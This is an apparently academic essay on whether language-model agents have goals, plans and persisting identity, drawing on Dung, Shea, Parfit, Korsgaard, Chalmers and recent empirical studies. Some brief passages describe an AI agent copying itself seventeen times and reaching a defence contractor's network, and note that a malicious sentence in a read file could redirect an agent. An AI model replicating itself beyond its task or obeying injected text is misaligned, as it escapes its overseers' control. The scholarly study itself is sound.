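Different stages of a modern language model's training fall on different sides of this distinction. Developers first train the model to predict fixed text. If it gets a word wrong, the next example contains the right word anyway, so its choice doesn't affect its later inputs. When they later train it to repair programs and reward it only if the tests pass, an early edit can make a later one possible. On Butlin's account, only the later training could produce an agent.

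Because the account depends on a system's history, it implies that an exact duplicate of a trained network, produced by accident, would have no goals. The duplicate would do everything the original does, but it would have learned nothing. Philosophers who explain goals by their origins often accept this strange result. Those who think a system's present state determines its goals will treat its history only as good evidence of them.

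### Dung's profile

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung doubts that any single condition can cover everything we use the word "agent" for, and proposes scoring a system on five dimensions. These include "efficacy", meaning direct impact, and "intentionality", meaning acting for reasons.

| Dimension | What earns a high score | A low scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Choosing actions by the value of their outcomes | A pocket calculator |
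| Autonomy | Starting one's own activity and learning from the world | A television |
| Efficacy | Changing the world without anyone's help | A person with locked-in syndrome |
| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over a long time | A chatbot that keeps nothing between conversations |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | A bacterium |

Dung wouldn't count a system as an agent if it had no goals. A robot that moved at random might start itself and knock things over without help, but these abilities wouldn't serve any goal. In the minimal sense, which comes from Dennett, a system is goal-directed if saying that it aims for certain states helps to predict what it does. The fuller sense depends on the system's inner processing. A system under habitual control has learned that an action is good in a situation, whereas one under goal-directed control represents what the action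 would lead to and how good that would be, and chooses accordingly.

Psychologists can tell these apart in rats. They teach a rat to press a lever for food pellets, then make it ill after it eats the pellets so that it finds them disgusting. Finally, they let it press the lever again, but no pellets come out. A rat that presses for the sake of the pellets should now press less, but one that presses from habit will carry on, since nothing has happened to make pressing itself seem bad. This is a more careful version of moving the goal on the grid, because the rat has to combine two things it learned separately.

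Acting for reasons is the most demanding of the five. Butlin has argued elsewhere that a reinforcement learner acts for reasons if it represents both the outcomes of its actions and how good those outcomes would be. Dung replies that this is enough only for goal-directed control. When someone reaches for a cup, their brain compares the likely results of different muscle movements. The person is unaware of these calculations and can't reflect on them, so they aren't the person's reasons. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, though there may be other ways to qualify.

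On this scheme, one system is more of an agent overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A woman with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, plans and reasons far better than a robot vacuum, but the vacuum scores higher on efficacy. So there is no answer to which is more of an agent overall. This is hard to believe, and suggests that the dimensions don't all matter equally. The profile describes how systems differ more convincingly than it ranks them.

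### Undoing one's own work

None of the five scores directly measures whether a system's goals fit together. Shea (2025) argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that they need to. Shea calls a system outcome-directed if its behaviour shows a pattern of bringing about certain outcomes, and goal-directed if real inner representations of goals produce that behaviour. A theory of outcome-directedness guarantees some coherence, because someone who interprets a system purely from its behaviour can only find goals where the behaviour is coherent. A theory of goal-directedness does not guarantee this, because each inner state could represent its own goal even if the goals conflict.

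Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, gives the example of a guest at a buffet who wants food and also wants his friends to think well of him. He can give up some food for their good opinion, or the other way round. But if he keeps changing how much each matters to him, he'll undo what he gained with one action when he takes the next.

The coding agent can have the same problem. Suppose the program it is repairing takes 800 milliseconds to respond and uses one gigabyte of memory. A cache, which stores answers for reuse, would cut the time to 200 milliseconds but raise memory to three gigabytes. In one session, the agent reads a complaint about speed. It gives one point for each 100 milliseconds saved and subtracts two for each extra gigabyte, so the cache scores 6 − 4 = 2 and the agent adds it. The next session starts with a complaint about memory, and the agent now counts each gigabyte as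 four points. Removing the cache scores 8 − 6 = 2, so the agent removes it. The agent did the arithmetic correctly and recorded a gain in both sessions, but the program is the same as before the first. Any fixed penalty for memory would have prevented this, because the agent would favour having the cache in both sessions if the penalty were below three points per gigabyte, and not having it in both if the penalty were above three.

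Shea concludes that agents need mechanisms that keep such trade-offs fairly stable, and need them more as they pursue goals in more sophisticated ways. A guest who dithers between the buffet and his friends is arguably still acting each time. Shea can accept this, since the proposal treats unity of purpose as another dimension that comes in degrees, and people are quite incoherent too. But if the trade-offs changed at every step, the system would hardly ever get what it wanted, even if one could still say that it wanted many things. There would then be little point in calling it one agent with several goals.

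### Can a model's preferences form one ranking?

A system that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would have this kind of trouble built in, so researchers have checked language models for such cycles. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. The list included getting a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options. If a model chose at random from each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did, and cycles got rarer as models got more capable.

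Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility to each outcome. They treated it as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues inferred that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, which become more coherent with scale.

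Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, disagree that one noisy ranking is enough to predict a model's preferences. They had seven open models compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, using four wordings and both orders. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city was bigger and which isotope had the longer half-life. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete. In every task, all the models were more inconsistent than a single ranking with uniform noise allows, even with the wording and order held fixed.

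Chawla and colleagues use voting theory to explain how a language model's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose the model answers from one of three rankings, each a third of the time: A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. The totals form a cycle even though none of the rankings contains one. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted language models' choices on data it had not seen better than one with a single ranking. The researchers call this a "parliament of thoughts", but stress that they are describing the choices and make no claim about the mechanism.

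These results conflict less than they seem to. Chawla and colleagues' main test is stricter than a check for cycles. If A beats B and B beats C, it requires A to beat C at least as often as the more frequent of those two wins. Suppose A always has utility 2 and B always has utility 1, while C averages 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A then beats B every time, B beats C 69% of the time and A beats C 84%. This fails the test because 84% is less than 100%, even though the ranking is clearly A, B, C. Mazeika and colleagues' model lets the noise differ from one outcome to another, so failing the test doesn't refute it. A real cycle like the one with the athlete does count against the model, at least for GPT-OSS 20B.

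The parliament doesn't fully explain the inconsistency either. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the best fit had effectively one ranking, so a mixture can't explain it there. Some of the largest mixtures came from questions of fact. OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five rankings for city populations, which unreliable guesses explain better than clashing values do. The fitting method also becomes less accurate at about five rankings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that when models are tested for consistent choices, the results vary with the prompt, model version and subject.

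In all these tests, the model makes each choice separately. A coding agent's later calls usually include its earlier choices, which might keep its trade-offs steadier than fresh samples would, or might just preserve a bad trade-off. The tests also measure the model's stated preferences. On Davidson's account, a desire has to move the system to act, and picking A or B on a questionnaire is weak evidence of that.

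### Planning for a word

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) provides better causal evidence about plans, on a very small scale. To finish "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it produces the noun. Hanna and Ameisen asked whether models choose the article to fit a noun they have already planned. They define hidden planning as having an inner state that causes the model both to produce a particular later word and to produce earlier words that fit that word.

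They require this much because finding information about a future word in a model's inner states isn't enough to show planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, one can predict many of its future outputs from its inner states, but counting in twos takes no planning.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. On sentences that needed "an", the smallest model always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" more than 80% of the time. Using an auxiliary network that breaks a model's activity into interpretable features, they found a feature for "accountant" that was active before the model had written the article. When they switched such features off, the models did worse on the "an" sentences. When they multiplied the features by five in cases where a model had failed, the model did much better, but boosting random features didn't help. Neither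 change made much difference to sentences that needed "a", which is the more common article and probably the default.

This resembles the test Davidson's followers wanted. The state for "accountant" causes "an" partly through other features that control the choice of article. When the researchers blocked those routes, most of the effect disappeared, so the state isn't just making the word "accountant" affect the output early.

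Longer plans are harder to find. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with a line about hunger and a starving rabbit. They found a state for "rabbit" that was active before the second line began, and altering that state changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same kind of planning in the Qwen models, using 985 opening lines. By altering the states for a rhyme's sound, they could make the larger models end on a different rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so the models had a rhyme in view but mostly didn't plan the words leading up to it.

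How far ahead a model looks may depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on an artificial grammar with models trained to find paths. While processing the prompt, the grammar models mainly carried information about the next few symbols, whereas the path-finding models carried a good deal about much later steps. Hanna and Ameisen consider this kind of evidence too weak on its own, but it fits their suggestion that models learn to plan where planning helps. They expect reinforcement learning to create more pressure to plan, because a model then has to continue from its own earlier choices.

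These are small models and short plans, and they provide little evidence about what the largest models of late 2026 can do. A coding agent also writes many of its plans down. On a functional account, it doesn't matter whether a plan is in the network's activity or in a file, as long as it functions as a plan. One can test a written plan by editing it and seeing whether the agent's next steps change. If they don't, something other than the written plan is producing the agent's behaviour, however sensible the plan looks.

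### A map and a useless key

An agent that takes a wrong turn may be confused about where it is, or may not be trying to get anywhere. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to distinguish these two explanations. They had GPT-OSS-20B move towards a visible goal in grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, with varying densities of walls. Its moves got worse as the grids got larger and the walls denser. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't following a fixed habit such as always going right.

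They also put a key on some grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its few wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key about two times in three. This is like testing the rat after spoiling its pellets. The agent mostly behaved as if it knew the key had no value, but it sometimes went for the key anyway. Arghal and colleagues suspect this came from associations learned in training, since keys in games usually serve a purpose.

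Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe, a small network that takes another network's activity as input, to predict what was on each square of the grid. It was right for about 70 to 75% of squares. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at identifying walls. They treat the decoded grid as the agent's own map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one, which suggests that the agent was often heading for the goal with an inaccurate map.

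A second probe predicted the next ten moves at once. After the model had reasoned in text, the probe got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. At best, it got all of the next five moves right only about 7% of the time, though the rate for guessing is about 0.1%.

The decoded map explains the agent's moves less well than it seems to from these numbers. On average, 82.5% of moves were right on the decoded map, but about 87% were right on the real grid. If the agent were going by the decoded map, that map should predict its moves better than the real grid does. Arghal and colleagues blame the probe for forcing a blurred position onto a single square, and the fit improves when they allow several possible positions. But some improvement was inevitable, because allowing more positions makes more moves count as right. When they copied in activity from a run with the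 agent or the goal in another place, the agent's moves changed only if they did it across all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. They haven't yet shown that the states the probe reads steer the agent.

### Knowing how and not bothering

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from effort in another way. They ask how much of what a model can do it actually puts into a task. Their score is

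GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model is asked to measure some blocks and stack the two tallest. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so two chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model measures well enough to reach 18 centimetres but reaches only 17, it scores 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 centimetres above that average that its skill allowed. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

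Each measurement has an error of about 10%, but the model can measure a block any number of times. For an 8-centimetre block, one measurement is typically off by 0.8 centimetres, and the average of sixteen is off by 0.2. All eight models that Everitt and colleagues tested in the spring of 2025 took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built the wrong towers without doing so.

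Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full marks, and the models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks. Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter.

The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a low score may not mean that a model is lazy. Developers also train models to be brief and to finish promptly, and a model pursuing those goals will seem to put little effort into the blocks task. The test also assumes that a model that can do each part could do them all together if it tried. A person can be good at listening and good at taking notes and still find it hard to do both at once. Everitt and colleagues checked that long contexts alone didn't explain the drop, and they found that the models nearly always understood how the parts fitted together. This makes lack of ability less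 likely but doesn't rule it out. All eight models are old, but the measure could be applied to a current coding agent if someone could break its work into parts.

### The dispute over belief

Researchers describe most of these experiments in terms of what a model believes or knows, which some philosophers think is a mistake. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued that language models might have beliefs, and that whether they do is an empirical question. The usual objection is that developers train a model to predict words, so it doesn't need to track the truth. They replied that natural selection favours whatever reproduces, yet it produced animals with beliefs, because keeping track of the world helps an animal survive. Doing so might also help a model predict text.

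Levinstein and Herrmann were much more sceptical about attempts to find a model's beliefs. Other researchers had trained probes to tell from a model's activity whether a sentence was true. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried such probes on sentences containing "not", the probes often failed. In a later paper they proposed four standards for a state that represents belief: it should be accurate and coherent, it should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it.

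At the IVADO symposium in May 2026, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi took the opposite view. As Facal reports it, she holds that current language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and are statistical systems that reproduce patterns in text. Their resemblance to agents doesn't show that they share the capacities that make agency possible. This is a fair warning against relying on resemblance, but we can't infer which states a system has from the fact that it is statistical. The Qwen models are statistical systems too, and some of them write "an" because of a state that stands for "accountant". To show that language models have no beliefs, one would have to say what a belief needs that these systems lack.

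The newer evidence meets the four standards only in part. The map in GPT-OSS-20B is fairly accurate, but nobody has established that the model uses it. The state for "accountant" clearly gets used, but it looks more like a plan to produce a word than a belief about a profession. Coherence is in doubt for some models, since OLMo's answers about city sizes don't fit any one ranking. Large models may well do better on all these points, but they would have to be tested to find out.

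Dung borrows another standard from the philosophers Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak, on which a belief must be separable from any particular desire. A thermostat fails this standard because the state that registers the cold also turns on the heater, so it can't serve any other purpose. A coding agent that has found the test files can use their location to repair them, copy them or warn the developer that someone has deleted one. Newen and Starzak also require the information to have some internal structure and to change with new evidence. An agent that reads an error message and corrects its notes appears to meet this requirement, whether the network or the notes make that possible.

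To act for reasons in Dung's demanding sense, a system must reflect on those reasons as well as have beliefs. Coding agents write paragraphs in which they weigh their reasons and sometimes revise their decisions. Gemini 1.5 Pro weighed its reasons and correctly concluded that it should measure the blocks again, but this conclusion didn't affect what it built.

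## Must an agent persist over time?

Gemini drew its conclusion about the blocks and built the tower within one short task. In longer work, hours can separate a decision from the action that should follow from it, and a coding agent may decide in one session and act in another. A plan made in the morning is useful only if its maker still exists, in some sense, to carry it out in the afternoon. (The next section covers how a plan binds its maker.) Learning from error also seems to require that the one who makes the mistake is the one who later does better. And blame is misplaced if the one who answers for a deed isn't the one who did it.

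### A man who becomes two

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1971) argued in *Personal Identity* that none of this depends on being the same person. In a case he took from David Wiggins, surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. People have survived with half their brain destroyed, so he would presumably survive if only one transplant worked. If both work, it is odd to say that he has died, since the second transplant's success can't turn the first into a failure. He can't be just one of the two, since nothing favours either. He can't easily be both, because they could live far apart and fail to recognise each other if they met.

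Parfit concluded that the question of who the man is has no good answer and doesn't need one. The man's relation to each of the two people contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. What matters can hold between one person and two others, even though identity can only hold one-to-one.

This applies to plans too. We normally say that people can intend only their own actions, so Parfit introduced "q-intention", which works like intention but doesn't require the planner and the doer to be the same person. Before the operation, the man can q-intend to continue his career as one of the two people and to try something new as the other. He can get them to do these things just by forming the intention, which he couldn't do with a stranger.

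What matters also comes in degrees. Parfit distinguished psychological connectedness, meaning direct links such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, from psychological continuity, which needs only an overlapping chain of such links. Suppose a coding agent rewrites its notes after each session and keeps 80% of their content each time. After ten rewrites, about 11% of the original notes remain (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). The chain is unbroken, but the direct connection between its ends is weak. Parfit thought connectedness mattered more than continuity. He also wrote in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) that when the connection to an earlier self is weak, a person may deserve less punishment for what that self did and be less bound by its promises.

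### One body, one life

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Christine Korsgaard replied that even if all this is true, people must still, for practical reasons, treat themselves as one agent over time. If the two halves of someone's brain disagreed about what to do and each sent its own orders to the limbs, neither would get anything done until they agreed. Korsgaard mentions a similar real case, in which a man with surgically separated hemispheres tried to hug his wife with one arm and shove her away with the other. She also argues that people have to deliberate as if something over and above their desires chose between those desires.

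This explains unity at a single moment. Korsgaard accepted that a body that lasts for decades could still house a series of agents. But careers, friendships and looking after one's health all take time, and nobody can pursue them without counting on their later self to continue. She therefore concluded that "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead", which reverses the usual order of explanation.

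The argument gives each person a very good reason to act as one agent. It doesn't show that some deeper fact makes them one, and Korsgaard didn't claim it did. She also allowed for "agents of different sizes", because a group of people can become a single agent by adopting a way to settle conflicts and make decisions, as the citizens of a state do.

Korsgaard's conclusion about bodies depends on technology. In a case from Thomas Nagel, people over thirty have themselves replicated in new matter every year. Korsgaard would count such a series as one person because it could carry out unified plans, but she wouldn't count several simultaneous copies as one, since they wouldn't necessarily lead a common life. Software can be copied in series or run as several copies at once, so we first need to know what there is to copy.

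### Four things that might persist

The philosopher David Chalmers addresses this question in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). In the abstract for Lehigh University's Selfridge Lecture on the same subject, he describes the systems we talk to as at least "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He can then ask which thing has these states without first deciding whether that thing has a mind.

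Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list five things Chalmers looks for in a candidate. It should actually process the inputs and outputs, last through a conversation, have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, really have the beliefs and desires it appears to have, and be a single unified system. The weights do badly because they don't change during a conversation and produce very different behaviour in different conversations. A particular piece of hardware also does badly, because a company may process one message in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, and each server handles many other conversations at the same time.

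A better candidate is what Chalmers calls a virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens. But some services switch models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers settles on the thread, a chain of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the last. He compares this with the television series *Severance*, whose office workers have one set of memories at work and another at home. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the account deals mostly with mechanics and leaves out phenomenology, or what experience is like. That is a serious gap in a theory of minds, but it matters less if the question is only what carries out a plan.

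The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the lasting conversational partner an illusion. He thinks nothing in a conversation persists in the relevant way, because only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of the model's processing to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a language model also stores intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word) and looks them up when it produces later ones. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 of these links to earlier tokens, one for each combination of attention head, layer and earlier position. The number alone doesn't prove much, since plenty of software moves a lot of data. The information the links carry is better evidence. For example, Claude's plan to end a line on "rabbit" reached the later words through such links.

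If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive the words but not the plan, and might well choose a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin therefore count two minds in such a conversation, while Chalmers counts one thread. If the same model moves to a new server, it rereads the transcript and rebuilds nearly the same states, so the plan survives.

The remaining candidate is the character that the model plays. Christina Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles and found that the largest difference in their internal activity was between roles like teacher and librarian, which resemble the usual helpful assistant, and roles like ghost and demon. In a long conversation about its own experience, Qwen 3 32B drifted away from the assistant-like roles and began generating claims that it was conscious. Beckmann and Butlin then altered the stored states from the model's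 earlier replies without changing the text. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered one called itself a "language model" every time. The experiment, which they describe as preliminary, suggests that the character depends partly on stored states and not just on the transcript.

If the character is the agent, an agent can end halfway through a conversation. The agent could instead be the mechanisms in the model that produce the character wherever it appears, in which case thousands of conversations involve the same agent. Beckmann and Butlin take both ideas seriously, but they raise the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod went through his head. People said he was "no longer Gage", yet we usually think the same man survived with a different personality.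 He still had his memories, and a new character in a conversation likewise has access to the earlier part of that conversation.

| Candidate | When it starts | When it ends | What copying does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developers finish training that version | Nobody has the file any more | Produces any number of exact duplicates |
| Instance | A conversation or task begins | Nobody continues it | The same model can rebuild it elsewhere from the full transcript |
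| Scaffolded system with its memory | Someone sets up the software and its folder | Someone deletes the folder or dismantles the system | Both copies start with the same notes, then write their own |
| Character | The model settles into it | The model drifts out of it, though it may return | It can appear in many conversations at once |

### One agent stopped, two restarted

Suppose a developer stops the coding agent, copies its notes and the program it is repairing onto two machines, and restarts the agent on both. The agent had written in its notes that the login test was failing, that the last attempted fix had wiped some users' saved settings, and that the next step was to rewrite the settings file.

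The weights haven't stopped, since other people were using them throughout. The morning's instance has ended and two new ones have begun. Neither has the morning instance's internal states, because the notes are only a summary. If the developer had copied the full transcript instead, the same model would have rebuilt nearly the same states on both machines. The character is still the same helpful assistant. The scaffolded system is like the man with the divided brain. Restarting it on one machine would have counted as continuing, so it is strange to say that a second restart ended it. But neither copy has a better claim than the other to be the original.

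The answer to "Did the agent survive?" therefore depends on the candidate, but the developer doesn't need an answer. Both copies have the plan and can carry it out, and both can avoid wiping the settings again. If a user asks what happened to their settings, either copy can use its record to explain the loss and help repair it. This supports Parfit's claim that the things we want from persistence don't require identity.

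The problem is that both copies start rewriting the same file. Parfit noted that someone about to divide can give his successors different jobs only if he can tell them apart in advance. If the agent had known it would be copied, it could have left a note assigning the settings to one machine and the tests to the other. But it couldn't have settled a dilemma this way. If it was torn between a quick patch and a slow, thorough repair, and assigned the thorough repair to the second machine, the copy there would be just as tempted by the patch.

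If the two copies work on separate versions of the program for different customers, they can work independently. But if they have to deliver one program, contradictory edits will keep both from succeeding, so they need a way to settle disagreements. The shared program then plays the same role as the shared body in Korsgaard's argument, and the two copies have a reason to form one larger agent.

### Measuring a stable identity

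Some researchers doubt that a language-model agent is stable enough to count as one thing even when nobody copies it. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that we must be able to tell an agent apart from its surroundings, that it must continue through a session and persist across sessions, and that it must not contradict itself. They think four features of language models undermine this:

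- The model is stateless, so it keeps no record from one call to the next.
- It is stochastic, so the same prompt can produce different outputs.
- It is sensitive to wording, so a small change in the prompt can produce a large change in behaviour.
- It is linguistically mediated, meaning that it receives the description of itself, its task and its environment all as text.

Perrier and Bennett don't think memory files solve these problems, because the model only takes them in as more context. Two agents can also share a model and have overlapping memories, which makes it hard to draw a boundary between them. Perrier and Bennett distinguish these agents from people and companies, which also change, because a person persists however anyone describes them and a company's identity is supported by stable legal practices. They suspect that engineers can't remove the instability without losing some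 of the models' versatility.

Statelessness is the least convincing of the four points, because the model is stateless but the whole system, which includes its notes, is not. Randomness isn't decisive either, because a man who tosses a coin to choose between two routes is the same man whichever he takes. The two points about language are harder to answer. A malicious sentence in a file the agent reads could redirect its work, whereas few people would abandon their employer's project because of a line in a manual. Perrier and Bennett also wrote that nobody can reliably identify agentic behaviour in a model's internal activity, though Hanna and Ameisen's work on planning for a word now provides a small exception.

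In a follow-up, *Agent Identity Evals*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) proposed measures of identifiability, continuity, consistency, persistence and recovery after a disturbance. To measure continuity, for example, a tester tells the agent that its ID is 2934, asks for the ID a few steps later, and counts how often it gets such questions right. To measure persistence, the tester asks in each of D sessions who the agent is and what it is trying to do, then compares neighbouring answers:

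P = (1 / (D − 1)) × Σ max(0, 1 − d(F_t, F_t+1) / (d_max + ε))

Here F_t is the answer in session t, d is the distance in meaning between two answers, d_max is the largest distance between any two answers, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In their experiments, simulated agents' descriptions of themselves moved further from the original prompt as the interactions went on.

The persistence score measures shifts in an agent's answers relative to the largest difference between any two sessions, so it doesn't reflect how far the agent has drifted overall. Suppose the answers shift steadily by 0.01 from one session to the next, so that the first and third are 0.02 apart. Each shift is half the maximum, and the score is about 0.5. An agent whose answers shift by 0.1 each time also scores about 0.5, although it has drifted ten times as far. With only two sessions, almost any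 difference gives a score near zero, because the only shift is also the largest. Some drift is also appropriate. An agent that was looking for a bug yesterday and is fixing it today should give a different answer about its current goal.

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, tested a case closer to the restarted coding agent. They gave agents a file describing an invented identity, including a name, a mission and a "parent" identity that came before it. The agent reloaded the file in a new conversation for each question, so anything that persisted did so in the file, not in the weights. They tested 16 identities on three versions of GPT-5.6. The agents named the parent in all 48 cases when asked directly, but in only one when asked for four sentences about who they were and where they came from.

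The agents still had the information, and "where you come from" is a vague way to ask for a parent. In a follow-up with eight identities, asking for the specific fields increased the number of self-portraits containing three key identifiers from none to seven. So an agent can have a fact about itself stored and still not use it unless prompted. Similarly, a warning about the settings in the coding agent's notes wouldn't guarantee that it is careful with them. Zhao and Zhao didn't follow any single agent over a long period, so their results can't show how well identity persists over months of work.

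### Counting by goals

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, look to an agent's goals for what unites it. They imagine a Claude agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a family's internet connection. The copies consult models from other companies, and at some point the family's network starts using a defence contractor's network. They call tracing each action to a responsible human "thin" identification. "Thick" identification means sorting the AI processes into lasting units with stable, coherent goals. They want thick identification mainly for legal reasons, since a penalty deters only a system whose goals it affects.

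They explain the idea with identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did won't change Betty's behaviour, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both are satisfied as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes, and the law has to treat them as one agent.

By this standard, the two copies of the coding agent are one agent if their only goal is a working program. They become two if the developer asks one to put speed above all else and the other to put saving memory above all else, even though their weights are still identical. The standard also affects what counts as shutting an agent down. Closing a conversation may end an agent if each conversation has its own goal, but it ends very little if every instance of the model has the same goals.

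Shared goals don't seem to be enough to make one agent, however. Two scientists may both want a disease cured and not care who cures it, but if they have never heard of each other, they aren't acting as one. Korsgaard's citizens become a state by adopting a way to make decisions, which takes more than wanting the same things. The number of agents would also depend on how finely we describe their goals, since two copies that both want to repair the program may want to repair different parts of it.

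Arbel and colleagues expect AI systems to do some of the sorting themselves. They propose companies that humans own and AIs run, each with its own money and computing power. The AIs in charge would have a strong reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, because others might waste the company's resources. Sharing property would push these systems towards unity, much as having a single body does for a person.

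### Amnesia and short-lived agents

Severe amnesia is a problem for the view that agents must remember what they have done. After surgeons removed part of Henry Molaison's brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy, he could hardly form any lasting memories of new events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he watched his hand in a mirror, which is difficult. He made fewer mistakes over three days of practice, although he didn't remember having done the task before. Nobody would deny that he was acting when he drew the line.

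Molaison still had the same body, much of his earlier memory and a recognisable character. So his case shows that an agent can do without memories of its recent actions, but not that it can do without persisting at all. The coding agent is almost his opposite, because it can read exactly what it did yesterday but practice does not change its weights.

Korsgaard thought the idea of a momentary agent was unintelligible, because choosing any action, however trivial, takes the chooser some way into the future. This rules out an agent with no duration, but not one that lasts only as long as its action. Claude needed very little time to write a line ending in "rabbit", but its plan lasted long enough to shape the words before the rhyme. A single step of the model's processing couldn't have written the line, because each step produces only one token. Likewise, one session may be long enough to fix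 a failing test, while a repair that takes all day needs an agent that lasts all day, such as the scaffolded system with its notes.

To answer for an action, an agent must persist even longer, because it can only be questioned afterwards. It doesn't need to persist that long to act. For example, a man who dies immediately after signing his will has still signed it.

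## What is it to be committed to a plan?

An agent that runs all day can still abandon its decisions every few minutes. If the coding agent decides in the morning to rewrite the settings file, then turns to something else at the next error message, its notes are of little use. Michael Bratman's planning theory is the best-known account of what such an agent lacks. On this theory, an intention is part of a plan someone has adopted, and adopting a plan changes how they think as well as what they do.

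### Wanting something most

Intending to do something is different from wanting it most. Suppose that at noon a woman would rather see a film tonight than go to a concert. She may still be undecided, in which case she'll keep reading reviews and won't yet turn down a friend who has a spare concert ticket. Once she intends to see the film, she treats the question as settled unless something makes her reconsider. People can also settle a question without wanting one option more. If two bookshops are equally good, she can pick one and look up the bus that goes there.

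In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman says that plans settle what to do, raise the question of how to do it, and rule out solutions that conflict with them. Bratman, Israel and Pollack had already applied this idea to machines in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). A person who plans to attend a meeting has to work out how to get there, but she can ignore anything that would make her miss it and plan the rest of the day on the assumption that she'll be there. This saves a lot of thinking, which matters because the world can change while an agent is still deliberating.

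Plans can do this only if they meet certain norms. They must be consistent with each other and with the agent's beliefs. They must be means-end coherent, so the agent must fill in the steps in time to take them. They must also be stable, meaning the agent doesn't reconsider them without good reason. But they needn't be complete. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for a book, but not with a plan to buy the book somehow, since a credit card would do.

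Desires don't have to be consistent in this way. Someone can reasonably want to spend tonight in Paris and want to spend it in Rome, but can't reasonably intend both. Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, used this difference to show that people can do something intentionally without having intended to do it. A man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both. If he hits the first target, he does so intentionally. But he can't have intended to hit it, because he would then have intended to hit the second one too, knowing he couldn't do both. So evidence that a system is trying to reach a goal isn't yet evidence that it is committed to reaching it.

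### When to think again

Bratman and colleagues proposed a filter that discards options conflicting with the agent's plans, and an override that lets some of them through. The override has to be sensitive enough that the agent stops when it should, but not so sensitive that the agent reconsiders at every surprise, because then its plans would save it no thinking.

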